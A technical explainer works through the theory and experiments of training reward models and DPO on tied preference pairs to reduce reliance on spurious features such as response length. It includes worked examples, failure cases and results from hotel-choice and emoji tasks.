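Suppose that the labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with weights $\theta^\dagger$, and that these weights are zero for every spurious feature. Take a pair in arbitrary order, with feature difference $\delta$. The first response wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^\dagger \cdot \delta)$, which is about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\theta^\dagger \cdot \delta$ when preferences are weak. The winner-minus-loser difference is $\delta$ if the first response wins and $-\delta$ if it loses, so on average it is about $\tfrac12\,\delta\,(\theta^\dagger \cdot \delta)$. Averaging over all pairs gives

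$$\mu \approx \tfrac12\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger.$$

Putting this into the equilibrium equation gives $\Sigma\theta = \frac{1}{\beta}\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{\theta^\dagger}{\beta}.$$

The reward model's weight on length, the spurious feature, is zero because the annotators' weight on it is zero. With the same $\Sigma$ and $\theta^\dagger = (0.20, 0)$, the averages are $\mu = (0.10, 0.05)$. Mean bias contributes 0.067 to the length weight and leakage contributes −0.067, so they cancel and the reward model's weights are $(0.10, 0)$. The reward model ignores length even though winners are still longer on average and longer responses are still more accurate.

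The result holds for margins of any size, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probability for every pair equals the true probability, and $\theta = \theta^\dagger/\beta$ achieves that. If the annotators at deployment follow the same rule, these weights are also best there, so the shift error is zero even if the correlation between length and accuracy reverses.

A blog post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, makes a stronger claim than the theorem supports. According to the post, DPO and RLHF make AIs care about "every feature of actions that correlates with true value", even with unlimited data and labels that never point the wrong way. The calculation above doesn't quite cover this case because it assumes Bradley-Terry labels, which sometimes do point the wrong way. But the channels also cancel under perfect labels if accuracy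 alone decides the label and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in accuracy, as it is for normally distributed features. If length levels off as accuracy rises, perfect labels can leave a length weight in the small-margin equation. Small margins are hard to reconcile with perfect labels, though, because when the better response is always preferred, wider margins always lower the loss and the weights never converge.

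Moya and colleagues correctly point out that their theory doesn't require Bradley-Terry annotators, only the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, but this doesn't tell us which averages real annotators produce. A correlation between a spurious feature and quality is therefore not enough to keep a weight on that feature. Something else has to keep the data off the cancellation line or stop training before it reaches the solution.

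### What keeps the weight from disappearing

The simplest cause is that annotators respond to the feature. Annotators with $\theta^\dagger = (0.16, 0.08)$ would produce the averages $(0.10, 0.08)$ in the first example. They give length half as much weight as accuracy, and the reward model learns the same weights. No amount of data from such annotators will remove the length weight, because the model has correctly learned how they choose.

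In two of their linear experiments, Moya and colleagues built in this kind of direct link between the spurious features and the label. In one, simulated annotators use both core and spurious features, which are independent of each other, so nothing can leak. The margins grew well past 1, and the equation's prediction matched only after a correction for the curve. The other experiment has no annotators. The researchers draw $\Delta\phi$ directly from a normal distribution and choose its average freely, so the average need not lie on the cancellation line. The margins stayed below 1, and over 15,000 training steps the spurious weights rose to about the size that the equation predicts. Both experiments support the equation, but they don't test whether a correlation with quality is enough, because the link to the label was direct.

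A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* describes an extreme version. Suppose annotators label responses by how good they look at a glance, which has a 0.8 correlation with how good they actually are. The AI then puts nearly all its weight on looks, because they predict the label better than actual quality does. This is the reverse of the cancellation result, since the core feature, actual quality, gets almost no weight.

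Even if annotators judge only quality, the reward model has to infer quality from features of the text, many of which it measures imperfectly. For instance, it may be unable to determine whether equal parts of vinegar and water is the right mixture for a kettle. Suppose the true difference in quality between two responses has a variance of 1. The model's measure of accuracy equals that difference plus noise with a variance of 0.25, and the difference in length equals it plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The equation then gives accuracy four times the weight of length, because each weight is proportional to how precisely its feature measures quality. If the model could measure accuracy without noise, the length weight would be zero, as in the cancellation result.

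In this situation, using length improves the model's predictions on the training data and causes errors only when length stops tracking quality. Noise of this kind is probably a common cause of the reliance in real reward models, because judging content is much harder than counting words. It would also fit the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues simulate this case. The labels depend only on a hidden utility, and ten core and ten spurious features are all noisy measurements of it. The settings make the two groups equally informative in training. The researchers trained a linear model until the gradient was practically zero, so unfinished training can't explain the weight that remained on the spurious features.

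The neural-network experiment in the earlier paper also gives the model noisy core features. The data contain ten core features, ten spurious ones, and a shortcut feature. The shortcut has a coefficient of 6 on quality and noise of only 0.15, compared with noise of 1 in the core features, so it indicates quality far more precisely than the core features do together. Accuracy on the reversed test stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, as one would expect if the shortcut was the better predictor at every size.

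Preference data also cannot separate the effects of features that always change together. Moya and colleagues give an example with five items, three core features and one spurious feature, where the training data compare only three combinations of the items. Whenever the second core feature changes, the spurious feature changes by the same amount, so the data determine only the sum of their weights. The true weights are 0.1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. If both weights start at zero, training raises both to 0.05, however many of these pairs are used. The model then scores a response with only the spurious feature the same as a response with only the second core feature. This example falls outside the theorem, which requires that $\Sigma$ be invertible, and the blog post also rules out perfect correlations. Real datasets may still contain features that nearly always appear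 together.

The last cause is training that stops early or penalizes large weights. In the example where the channels cancel, training at first pushes both weights up in proportion to $\mu$, so length gains half as much as accuracy. With small steps, the length weight peaks at about 0.019, when the accuracy weight is about 0.062. The length weight then falls back towards zero while the accuracy weight climbs to 0.10. A developer who stops at the peak keeps a length weight that further training would have removed. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Adding $\tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss permanently leaves the weights at 0.047 for accuracy and 0.013 for length.

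In the third linear experiment, simulated annotators use only the core features, which correlate with the spurious ones. The spurious weights also overshot and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted size. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had become too large for the straight-line approximation. Slow training may also explain some of it. At their learning rate and $\beta = 0.5$, a combination of features for which $\Sigma$ has an eigenvalue of 0.5 would still have about a tenth of the way to go.

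Their test of deployment error is harder to explain. According to the listed settings, the labels again depend only on core features, the correlation is 0.75, and the weights are capped at a size of 1. The penalty on large weights is too small to matter. The cap could leave some weight on the spurious features if the annotators' own weights are larger than 1. But accuracy levelled off just below chance when the spurious features changed sign. The cap can't explain that if core and spurious features have equal variance, because the core features would outweigh the reversed spurious ones even under a very tight cap. The spurious features probably had greater variance or some other link to the labels. The experiment shows an error that more data didn't remove, but it isn't good evidence that correlation with quality was the cause.

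Early stopping is the only cause described here that more data can fix, because a single pass over a larger dataset includes more training steps. The fix can be very slow if the features are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.99, the reward model learns to separate the effects of two features about 200 times more slowly than it learns their combined effect.

The experiment with a language model combines several of these conditions. The hotel descriptions include building age, lobby size and five other spurious details that follow the hotel's true utility with a correlation strength of 0.99. The model has to combine the core information from price, distance, star rating and amenities, and it trains for one pass over 5,000 strict pairs. The later version of the task in *Selective Tie Learning* lowers the correlation strength to 0.85 but adds noise to each hotel's utility that the description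 never mentions. The spurious details follow this noisy utility, so lobby size contains information about the right answer that price and star rating lack. Using lobby size therefore helps a model predict the labels, even though the labels depend only on utility.

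## How does training on ties reduce the weight on a feature?

Adding strict pairs from the same source doesn't change the values the weights settle at, because those values depend on averages over the source. Ties change those averages. Moya and colleagues calculate the effect for the same simplified model in their paper on spurious correlations.

### The loss on a single tie

A tie that a developer enters twice, once with each response as the winner, has the same average loss at margin $m$ as a tie with a half-and-half label:

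$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big].$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the margin is zero, and it rises to 1.127 at a margin of 2 in either direction. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues derive its slope as $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$, which is 0 at a margin of zero, 0.23 at 1 and 0.38 at 2. The slope never exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, so a few ties with extreme margins can't dominate training.

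A single coin-flip label has the same effect on average. Suppose the model gives the longer of two tied responses a margin of 1. If the label favours the longer response, the loss pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.27, which is the probability the model gives to the shorter one. If the label favours the shorter response, the loss pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.73. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average push is downward with a strength of 0.23. The labels contain no information about which response is better, but on average they penalize the model for scoring one above the other.

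When the model gives both responses in a tie the same score, the margin is zero and the two pushes are equally strong, so the tie has no effect on average. A reward model that starts with all weights at zero gives every response the same score, so ties have no effect at the start of training. They begin to reduce the weight on length once the strict pairs have given it some weight.

In DPO, a margin of zero means the policy favours one response over the other exactly as much as the starting model did. Ties can therefore keep DPO from adding a preference for length, but they don't remove one that the starting model already had. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that, in versions of DPO with an explicit probability for ties, adding tied pairs kept the policy closer to the starting model.

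### From one tie to the whole dataset

Let $d$ be the difference between the features of the two tied responses. The margin is $m = \beta\,\theta\cdot d$, and the gradient of the tie loss is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,d.$$

Training on the tie therefore moves the weights only along $d$. If the responses match in accuracy and differ in length, the accuracy entry of $d$ is zero, so training changes only the length weight.

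Ties add only to the part of the average push that opposes the weights. For small margins, they contribute $-\frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\theta$, where $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is the second moment of the differences between tied responses, and its entries are zero for every feature on which those responses match. Ties don't add to the constant part, which comes from the winners' lead $\mu$, because with random labels neither response leads on average. Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature in the spurious directions only, meaning that ties make the loss rise more steeply as a spurious weight moves away from zero.

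If strict pairs make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the two kinds of push balance when

$$\Big(\Sigma + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\Big)\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

Without the second term in the brackets, this is the equation for strict pairs alone. The factor $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ is the number of ties per strict pair.

In the example with accuracy and length, strict pairs alone gave weights of 0.08 and 0.04. Suppose a quarter of the data is now ties that match in accuracy and have an average squared length difference of 5, compared with 1 in the strict pairs. There is one tie for every three strict pairs, which adds 5/3 to the length entry of $\Sigma$. The equations become $\theta_a + 0.5\,\theta_l = 0.10$ and $0.5\,\theta_a + 2.67\,\theta_l = 0.08$, which give weights of 0.094 for accuracy and 0.012 for length. The table gives the results for other amounts of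 ties.

| Strict fraction α | Ties per 100 strict pairs | Accuracy weight | Length weight | Share of the original length weight | Upper bound on that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.089 | 0.023 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 33 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.097 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The smaller length weight makes the model less sensitive to a change in how length relates to quality. When the model was trained on strict pairs alone, the better response led by an average margin of 0.022, which fell to 0.010 when winners became shorter than losers by the same amount. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the average margin fell only from 0.021 to 0.017.

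The upper bound in the table is a corollary of the paper's theorem on tie training:

$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{s,\text{mix}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_s\rVert} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

The left side contains the sizes of the spurious weights with ties, $\theta_{s,\text{mix}}$, and without them, $\theta_s$. On the right, $\lambda_0$ is the average squared difference in each spurious feature within strict pairs, and $\sigma^2$ is the same quantity within ties. The corollary assumes that the spurious features are uncorrelated with each other and share the same $\lambda_0$ and $\sigma^2$.

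For a single spurious feature, solving the equations directly gives an exact ratio of the same form, except that $\lambda_0$ is replaced by the part of the feature's variation that the core features can't predict. In the example, accuracy predicts a quarter of the variation in length, so 0.75 replaces 1 and the ratio is 0.31 instead of 0.375.

### What happens to the other weights

The ties in the example don't directly change the accuracy weight, but it still rises from 0.080 to 0.094. The length weight had accounted for part of the model's prediction of the strict labels, so as it shrinks, the accuracy weight grows to compensate. As the length weight approaches zero, the accuracy weight approaches 0.10, the value it would have if the model were trained on the strict pairs without length as a feature. Moya and colleagues call this "causal decontamination".

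Training on ties can give accuracy more weight than annotators do. The strict pairs in the example might come from annotators who like length for its own sake, and 0.08 would then correctly reflect how much they value accuracy. In that case, the weight rises to 0.10 because accurate responses tend to be longer, so the weight on accuracy now includes some of the annotators' preference for length. This only rescales the scores when there is one core feature, but with several, those positively correlated with length would gain weight relative to the rest.

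If annotators judge only quality, training on strict pairs alone gives accuracy a weight of 0.10 and length a weight of 0. Adding any number of ties changes neither weight, because the term they add multiplies the length weight, which is already zero. An ordinary penalty on large weights would instead shrink the accuracy weight and leave some weight on length.

### The condition in the theorem

The theorem needs a condition, which the paper labels Assumption D.2. It concerns the part of the winners' lead on spurious features that the core weights don't account for:

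$$b = \mu_s - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma_{sc}\,\theta_c.$$

The condition is that adding ties does not increase the size of $b$, measured by $b^\top\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}b$. In the example, $b$ falls from 0.040 to 0.033 because the higher accuracy weight accounts for more of the winners' extra length. With only one spurious feature, the condition always holds because the exact ratio can never exceed the bound.

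Training on ties can fail when there are several spurious features. The condition excludes what Moya and colleagues call adversarial tie designs, but a developer could produce one by accident. Suppose the strict pairs give weights of 0.10 to accuracy, 0.08 to length and 0.04 to lists. Lists correlate with accuracy at 0.8, while length is unrelated to either. The developer then builds every tie from a long prose answer and a short list. The loss on these ties is lowest when the length bonus equals the list bonus, even if neither is zero. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and the variance is still 5, the length weight falls to 0.071, but the list weight rises to 0.065 and the accuracy weight falls to 0.080. The sum of the squared spurious weights is 16% higher than with strict pairs alone.

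The list weight moves more than the length weight because lists and accuracy are hard to tell apart in the strict pairs, so the model can exchange one for the other with little change in how well it fits those pairs. Using some ties that differ only in length and others that differ only in layout would avoid the problem. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues show that an individual tie can increase the total reliance on spurious features if its push points the wrong way once the strict pairs have readjusted the core weights. This is one reason to choose among ties instead of adding them all.

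### When the two responses are only nearly equal

The calculation so far assumes that the two responses match on every core feature, which is a stricter condition than equal quality. Two answers can also be equally good because one is more accurate and the other is clearer, and training on such a tie affects the weights for accuracy and clarity too. Many pairs that look equal also differ slightly in quality.

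Moya and colleagues extend the theory to near-ties with random labels. They assume that the core differences within near-ties have mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and are independent of the spurious differences. The accuracy entry of $\Sigma$ then grows by $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\tau^2$, just as the length entry grows by $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\sigma^2$. Near-ties therefore also shrink the accuracy weight towards zero, though more weakly if $\tau^2$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$.

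With $\tau^2 = 0.1$ and near-ties making up a quarter of the pairs, the weights in the main example are 0.090 for accuracy and 0.013 for length, almost the same as with exact ties. The researchers simulated five core and five spurious features with these variances, 0.1 and 5, and the results closely followed the theory. At $\tau^2 = 1$, the weights are 0.069 and 0.017, so the near-ties now reduce the accuracy weight more than they restore it. Above about $\tau^2 = 3.1$, the weight on length relative to accuracy is higher than it was without ties.

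Near-ties also change the weights of the model that had no length weight to begin with. At $\tau^2 = 0.1$, its accuracy weight falls from 0.10 to 0.096, and its length weight rises from 0 to 0.0007 because length partly makes up for the lower accuracy weight. This result depends on the independence assumption. If the longer response in a near-tie also tends to be the slightly better one, with a correlation of 0.5, random labels push the same model's length weight to −0.004. These errors are small. Moya and colleagues list as open questions how much mismatch tie training can tolerate and how to trade the number of ties against their quality.

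### Labelling the slightly better response

A developer who has found pairs of nearly equal responses could ask a judge which response in each pair is better and train on the answers. These pairs would also weaken the link between length and winning, as long as the longer response won about half the time, and they would teach the model something about quality.

Pairs that are close in quality provide little information about quality, though, because the update to the accuracy weight is proportional to the difference in accuracy and shrinks to zero as the responses approach equality. They also take the judge longer to compare than pairs with an obvious winner.

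The larger problem is that a judge's own taste for length has the most influence on close calls. Suppose the added pairs differ in length by 2.2 units and hardly at all in accuracy, and the judge picks the longer response 55% of the time. If these pairs replace the ties in the main example, the length weight ends at 0.043, slightly higher than the 0.040 from strict pairs alone and far above the 0.012 from random labels. In this example, the added pairs raise the length weight above 0.040 once the judge picks the longer response in more than about 54.5% of them.

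If the judge ignores length entirely, real labels should be at least as good as random ones, because they would pull the length weight towards zero without also reducing the accuracy weight. The argument for random labels on near-ties therefore depends on doubting that the judge ignores length. Random labels don't fully remove the judge's influence, because someone still has to decide which pairs count as equal, and that decision may carry the same bias.

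### Making the better response score lower on the feature

Another option is to build pairs in which the shorter response is better, and label it the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs of this kind, in which the losing response always had the exaggerated feature.

These pairs push harder against length than ties do. Suppose length gives the longer of two almost equally accurate responses a margin of $m$. If the label favours the shorter one, the push against length has strength $\sigma(m)$, which is 0.50 at a margin of zero, 0.73 at 1 and 0.88 at 2. A tie that the developer enters twice gives a combined push of $\tanh(m/2)$, or 0, 0.46 and 0.76 at the same margins. The tie's push is nearly as strong when the margin is large, but it takes two training examples, so per example it is never more than half as strong.

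When the length bonus is small, pairs in which the shorter response wins can reduce it far more efficiently than ties. In the main example, about 13 such pairs, each with a length difference of 2.2 units, would offset the length bonus from 1,000 strict pairs. The 333 ties in the earlier calculation only reduced it to 0.012.

However, these pairs keep lowering the length weight after it reaches zero. About 27 of them per 1,000 strict pairs would take it to −0.034, and the model would penalize long answers almost as much as it used to reward them. The developer has to find the right number of pairs by measuring the model's reliance on length during training. Ties that differ only in length don't need this tuning, because their loss is lowest when the length weight is exactly zero. Too many ties waste computation and dilute the strict pairs, but they don't make the model penalize length.

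Training on a tie stops pushing on the margin once it reaches zero, but this brings a feature's weight to zero only if the ties isolate that feature. In the earlier example, the long prose answers and short lists can have a margin of zero while length and lists both keep a positive weight, because the two effects cancel.

### Features that nobody has named

To build pairs in which the better response is shorter, a developer must already suspect that length is a spurious feature and be able to measure it. According to Moya and colleagues, tie training doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious features. The gradient supports this because training on a tie moves the weights along the whole difference $d$, which includes every feature that differs between the two responses, even those nobody has noticed. If one of two tied answers sounds more confident, training on that tie also pushes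 against a bonus for confidence.

The size of the effect depends on how much the feature varies within the ties. Suppose a quarter of the data are ties and the feature has the same statistics as length in the main example. The feature keeps 31% of its original weight if the developer has deliberately made the tied responses differ in it, with a variance of 5. It keeps 69% if it varies as much within ties as within strict pairs, which is more realistic for a feature that nobody has thought of. It keeps 98% if its variance within ties is only 0.05.

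A feature that doesn't vary within the ties can even gain weight. Suppose winners in the strict pairs are on average 0.06 units ahead on both length and lists. The two features correlate at 0.5 with each other and not at all with accuracy, and training on strict pairs alone gives each a weight of 0.04. The developer knows about length but not about lists, and uses ties that differ only in length for a quarter of the data. The length weight falls to 0.012, but the list weight rises to 0.054, because lists now account for some of the wins that length used to account for.

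Assumption D.2 holds in this case, and the theorem is still correct because it limits the combined size of the spurious weights, not each weight separately. With several spurious features, its guarantee for deployment caps the damage from the worst possible shift of a given size, but a particular shift can still do more damage than before. If lists stop indicating quality at deployment but length still does, the model trained on these ties will do worse than one trained on strict pairs alone.

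A developer can check whether length varies within a set of ties, but can't check this for a feature nobody has thought of. Such a feature is more likely to vary if the tied responses differ in many ways at once, provided the differences don't always occur in the same combination.

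## What have experiments with ties shown, and which ties help most?

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on linear models, a small neural network and a language model. They generated the data for all three, so they knew which features were spurious and could reverse the correlation between those features and quality at test time.

The linear models followed the theory closely. The researchers trained them on 8,000 pairs with five core and five spurious features, and gave the ties five times the spurious variance of the strict pairs. When ties make up 30% of the data, the upper bound on the remaining spurious weight is 32%. The measured weights matched the predicted curve for every share of ties up to one half. In a second run, they measured how far the core weights were from those of a model trained without spurious features, and found that ties reduced that distance by about 80%. These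 runs check the algebra, but a network that learns its own features could behave differently.

### A small network

In the network experiment described earlier, a shortcut feature indicated quality far more precisely than the core features did. A fixed random network scrambled all the features before they reached the reward model. To make a tie, the researchers paired a response with a copy that had the same core features but the opposite sign on every spurious feature, including the shortcut. They picked the winner by coin flip.

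With only strict pairs, accuracy on the reversed test stayed near 25% no matter how many the researchers used. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70% once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. Without ties, accuracy was about 70 points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than where they conflicted. Ties narrowed this gap to about 45 points, so the model still relied on the spurious features, but less.

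Ties made little visible difference in small training sets. Moya and colleagues attribute this to estimation error, which hides the benefit until there is enough data, but too few training steps could also explain it. The network made eight passes over the data in batches of 1,024 pairs, which is 16 updates for 2,000 pairs and about 250 for 32,000. Sixteen updates may be too few for the network to learn spurious weights from the strict pairs, which ties would then reduce. Training for longer on a small set would separate the two explanations.

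Half of the tied responses also resembled those in the reversed test, because reversing a response's spurious features produces the combination of features found in that test. The labels didn't indicate which of these responses were good, but the network trained on strict pairs had no examples of such combinations.

### Choosing between hotels

In the language-model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, chooses the better of two hotels for a user. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* includes one prompt with a 2.5-star hotel at $98 a night, 4.6 miles from the convention center, and a 4-star hotel at $300 a night, 1.9 miles away. Both descriptions also include the seven spurious details, such as lobby size, which nearly always favor the better hotel in training.

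Moya and colleagues trained one version of the model on the 5,000 strict pairs alone and others with about 2,140 ties added, which made ties 30% of the data. The two hotels in a tie were nearly equal in utility, and the researchers varied how much their spurious details differed:

- In *high-contrast* ties, which the paper calls informative, one hotel got the best values for all seven details and the other got the worst. A coin flip decided which.
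- In *low-contrast* ties, the details followed utility as they did in the strict pairs, so two nearly equal hotels had nearly the same details.
- In the mixtures, each tie had a 25% or 10% chance of being high-contrast.

The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test pairs of each kind.

| Ties added to the strict pairs | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
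| None | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| All high-contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| 25% high-contrast | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| 10% high-contrast | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| All low-contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

More contrast helped on the reversed test but made almost no difference when the correlation was removed. In that case, all four kinds of tie gave between 81.9% and 84.1% accuracy. The 74.0% figure for strict training also looks slightly too low, because the paper reports 74.5% accuracy when the first hotel was better and 77.8% when the second was, and the overall figure should lie between those two.

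High-contrast ties gave a higher score on the reversed test than on the one without a correlation, although a model that ignored the details would do equally well on both. A small remaining preference for large lobbies could explain the difference. When the correlation is reversed, the better hotel has worse details roughly in proportion to how much better it is, so its lead shrinks but survives. Random details, however, can overturn a close call. Learning to prefer small lobbies would also raise the reversed score, though it would probably lower accuracy on the ordinary test, so a high reversed score doesn't prove that the model ignores the details.

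The mixtures lost 2.9 and 1.5 points on the ordinary test. In the 25% mixture, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.3% when the second hotel was better, but rose from 89.5% to 92.8% when the first was. The model apparently became more likely to pick whichever hotel came first. The theory doesn't predict this, and it may be an accident of these particular runs, since the mixture with more high-contrast ties lost more accuracy but the set made up entirely of them lost none.

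In a separate experiment, Moya and colleagues varied the share of ties from 0% to 50%. Accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% to 86.4%, and the first 10% of ties, about 560 pairs, accounted for 11.4 points of that gain. The standard deviation across five runs fell from 2.9 to 0.9 points. In the main comparison, accuracy was 86.7% with ties as 30% of the data, so going from 30% to 50% seems to add little on this task.

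### Is the gain just extra data?

The models trained on ties also saw all 5,000 strict pairs, so they had 43% more data and about 43% more training steps, which could explain any improvement. Moya and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation in the same blog post. First, the small network's accuracy on the reversed test stayed flat as the number of strict pairs grew 64-fold. Second, training on high-contrast ties gave scores almost 10 points higher on the hotel task than training on the same number of low-contrast ties.

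The second argument shows that contrast matters, but it accounts for less than half of the gain. Low-contrast ties raised accuracy on the reversed test by 12.7 points, compared with 22.5 points for high-contrast ties. Moya and colleagues suggest that the random labels and small core differences in low-contrast ties act as a weak regularizer. Longer training could also have contributed. The paper doesn't report the obvious control of adding 2,140 more strict pairs to the hotel data.

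Moya and colleagues' later experiments for *Selective Tie Learning* give a better answer. In a new version of the hotel task, they added 100 well-chosen ties to 5,000 strict pairs, and accuracy on the reversed test rose from 30.5% to 55.9%. The ties increased the amount of data by 2%, far too little for quantity alone to explain the gain.

### Why some ties help more than others

*Selective Tie Learning*, which appeared in October 2026, addresses a practical problem. A developer may have thousands of candidate ties but want to train on only a few hundred of them. Moya and colleagues measure the reliance on spurious features by how much those features move the margins of strict pairs:

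$$E(\theta) = \text{average of } (\theta_s \cdot \Delta\phi_s)^2.$$

They call this the *spurious energy*. It is zero when spurious features never affect a margin, and the square makes a penalty on length count as much as a bonus. They then ask how much $E$ would fall if a developer added one tie with a very small weight to a model already trained on strict pairs. The answer is the tie's *influence*:

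$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m_j}{2}\Big)\,\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K_s^{-1} d_j \big\rangle.$$

Here $N$ is the number of strict pairs, $m_j$ is the model's margin on the tie, and $d_j$ is the difference between the spurious features of the tie's two responses. The $\tanh$ factor is the strength of the push, as in the gradient of the tie loss. The last factor, the alignment, determines whether the push lowers the overall reliance. The matrix $K_s$ accounts for the strict pairs' resistance to the push. It describes how the loss on those pairs curves as the spurious weights change and the core weights readjust.

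If the alignment and the margin have opposite signs, the influence is negative and the tie increases the reliance, as with the earlier ties between a long prose answer and a short list. With weights of 0.08 on length and 0.04 on lists, and responses one unit apart on each feature, the model scores the prose answer 0.04 higher. Training on the tie pushes the two weights in opposite directions with equal strength, but the strict pairs constrain the list weight much less, so the list weight rises by 2.8 units for every unit that the length weight falls.

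A tie whose responses differ only by one unit of lists has the same margin, 0.04, but lowers the reliance. A developer therefore can't tell from the margin alone whether a particular tie will help.

For small changes, the influences of several ties add up, so the best set of 500 ties is the 500 with the largest influence. In practice this is only approximate, because ties can overlap and ordinary training gives each tie far more weight than the calculation assumes. For example, if two ties both pair a long answer with a short one, training on one shrinks the margin of the other.

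Moya and colleagues checked the formula on linear models by adding one tie at a time and retraining, for 500 ties in each of five datasets. The predicted and measured changes differed by 4.2% overall. The predicted direction was correct for 99.8% of ties, including every tie predicted to increase the reliance.

### Picking the largest margins

Computing influence for a language model requires a gradient for every tie, an estimate of the curvature, and a separate set of ties for measuring the reliance. Computing the margin takes much less computation, because it depends only on the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to each response. Moya and colleagues therefore propose training on the ties with the largest margins, whichever response the model favors.

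They prove that this is the best rule for anyone who can see only the margins, provided that the differences within ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the strict pairs. Under that assumption, the expected influence of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to

$$m\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big).$$

A tie with a margin of 2 should then reduce the reliance 3.3 times as much as one with a margin of 1, and 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. A tie with a larger margin pushes the model more strongly, and is also more likely to differ in the direction the model relies on most.

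In the example with length and lists, the assumption requires that ties pairing long prose with a short list be no more common than ties pairing a long list with short prose. The rule would pick the second kind first because its margin is 0.12 instead of 0.04, and that kind lowers the reliance. If a developer's method of making ties only ever paired long prose with a short list, the rule would rank those ties by how strongly they push in an unhelpful direction.

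*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses a related method that reweights existing preference pairs instead of adding ties. The weights are chosen using susceptibilities, which estimate how a small change in the training data would change a reward model's behavior.

### What selection gains

Moya and colleagues compared choosing ties at random with choosing them by margin or by influence. On linear models, the 100 ties with the largest margins gave about the same accuracy on the reversed test as 300 random ones. On a small network, 500 ties chosen by either rule beat 500 random ties by about 7.5 points, and beat 1,500 random ones too.

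They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks. In the new hotel task, the model scores a full hotel profile instead of choosing between two hotels in a prompt, so the results aren't comparable with those of the first paper. Each tie pairs a winning hotel with a copy whose seven spurious details come from another hotel. Everything else stays the same, so the two have exactly equal utility.

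The emoji task uses real text from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired responses with human and model annotations of safety. The researchers kept pairs in which exactly one response was safe, then inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into each response, nearly always putting more into the safe one. Each tie pairs a safe response with its diamonds and the same response without them.

Each task had 5,000 strict pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

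| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

The improvement on the tests without a correlation matters because a reversed preference, such as a dislike of diamonds, would not help there. The researchers also measured the average squared margin between responses that differ only in spurious content. On hotels, it was 27.4 without ties, 5.1 with 500 random ties and 1.4 with the 500 ties selected by margin.

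The rule that needs less computation did about as well as influence on hotels and better on emojis, where influence reached 79.5% with the correlation removed. Each emoji tie compares some number of diamonds with none, so the largest margins probably belong to the responses with the most diamonds, which may explain the emoji result. If so, a developer who knows the spurious feature could skip the scoring and choose the ties that differ most in that feature, much as Moya and colleagues did by hand in their first hotel experiment. They didn't compare their rules with this method.

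They repeated both tasks with Qwen3-4B, a larger model from Alibaba, but with only one run. With 500 ties on hotels, accuracy on the reversed test was 62.6% for selection by margin, 66.2% for influence and 27.2% for random selection. The results were erratic, and selection by margin did worse with 400 ties (46.0%) than with 300 (55.7%). On emojis, selection by margin beat random selection, 71.1% to 63.4%.

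On the emoji task, adding all 2,000 ties removed Llama's reliance on the number of diamonds, but it also lowered accuracy on pairs like those in training from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is to be expected, since the number of diamonds does predict the label in those pairs. On the hotel task, accuracy did not fall, and was 97.8% before and 97.9% after.

### Retraining or continuing

In all these results, the model trained on ties started again from the original language model. A developer who finds a length bias in a finished model might prefer to continue training it with ties, so Moya and colleagues tested that too. With 100 ties on hotels, continuing scored higher on the reversed test, at 67.3% compared with 55.9% for starting again. With all 2,000 ties, starting again scored higher, at 95.3% compared with 80.2%.

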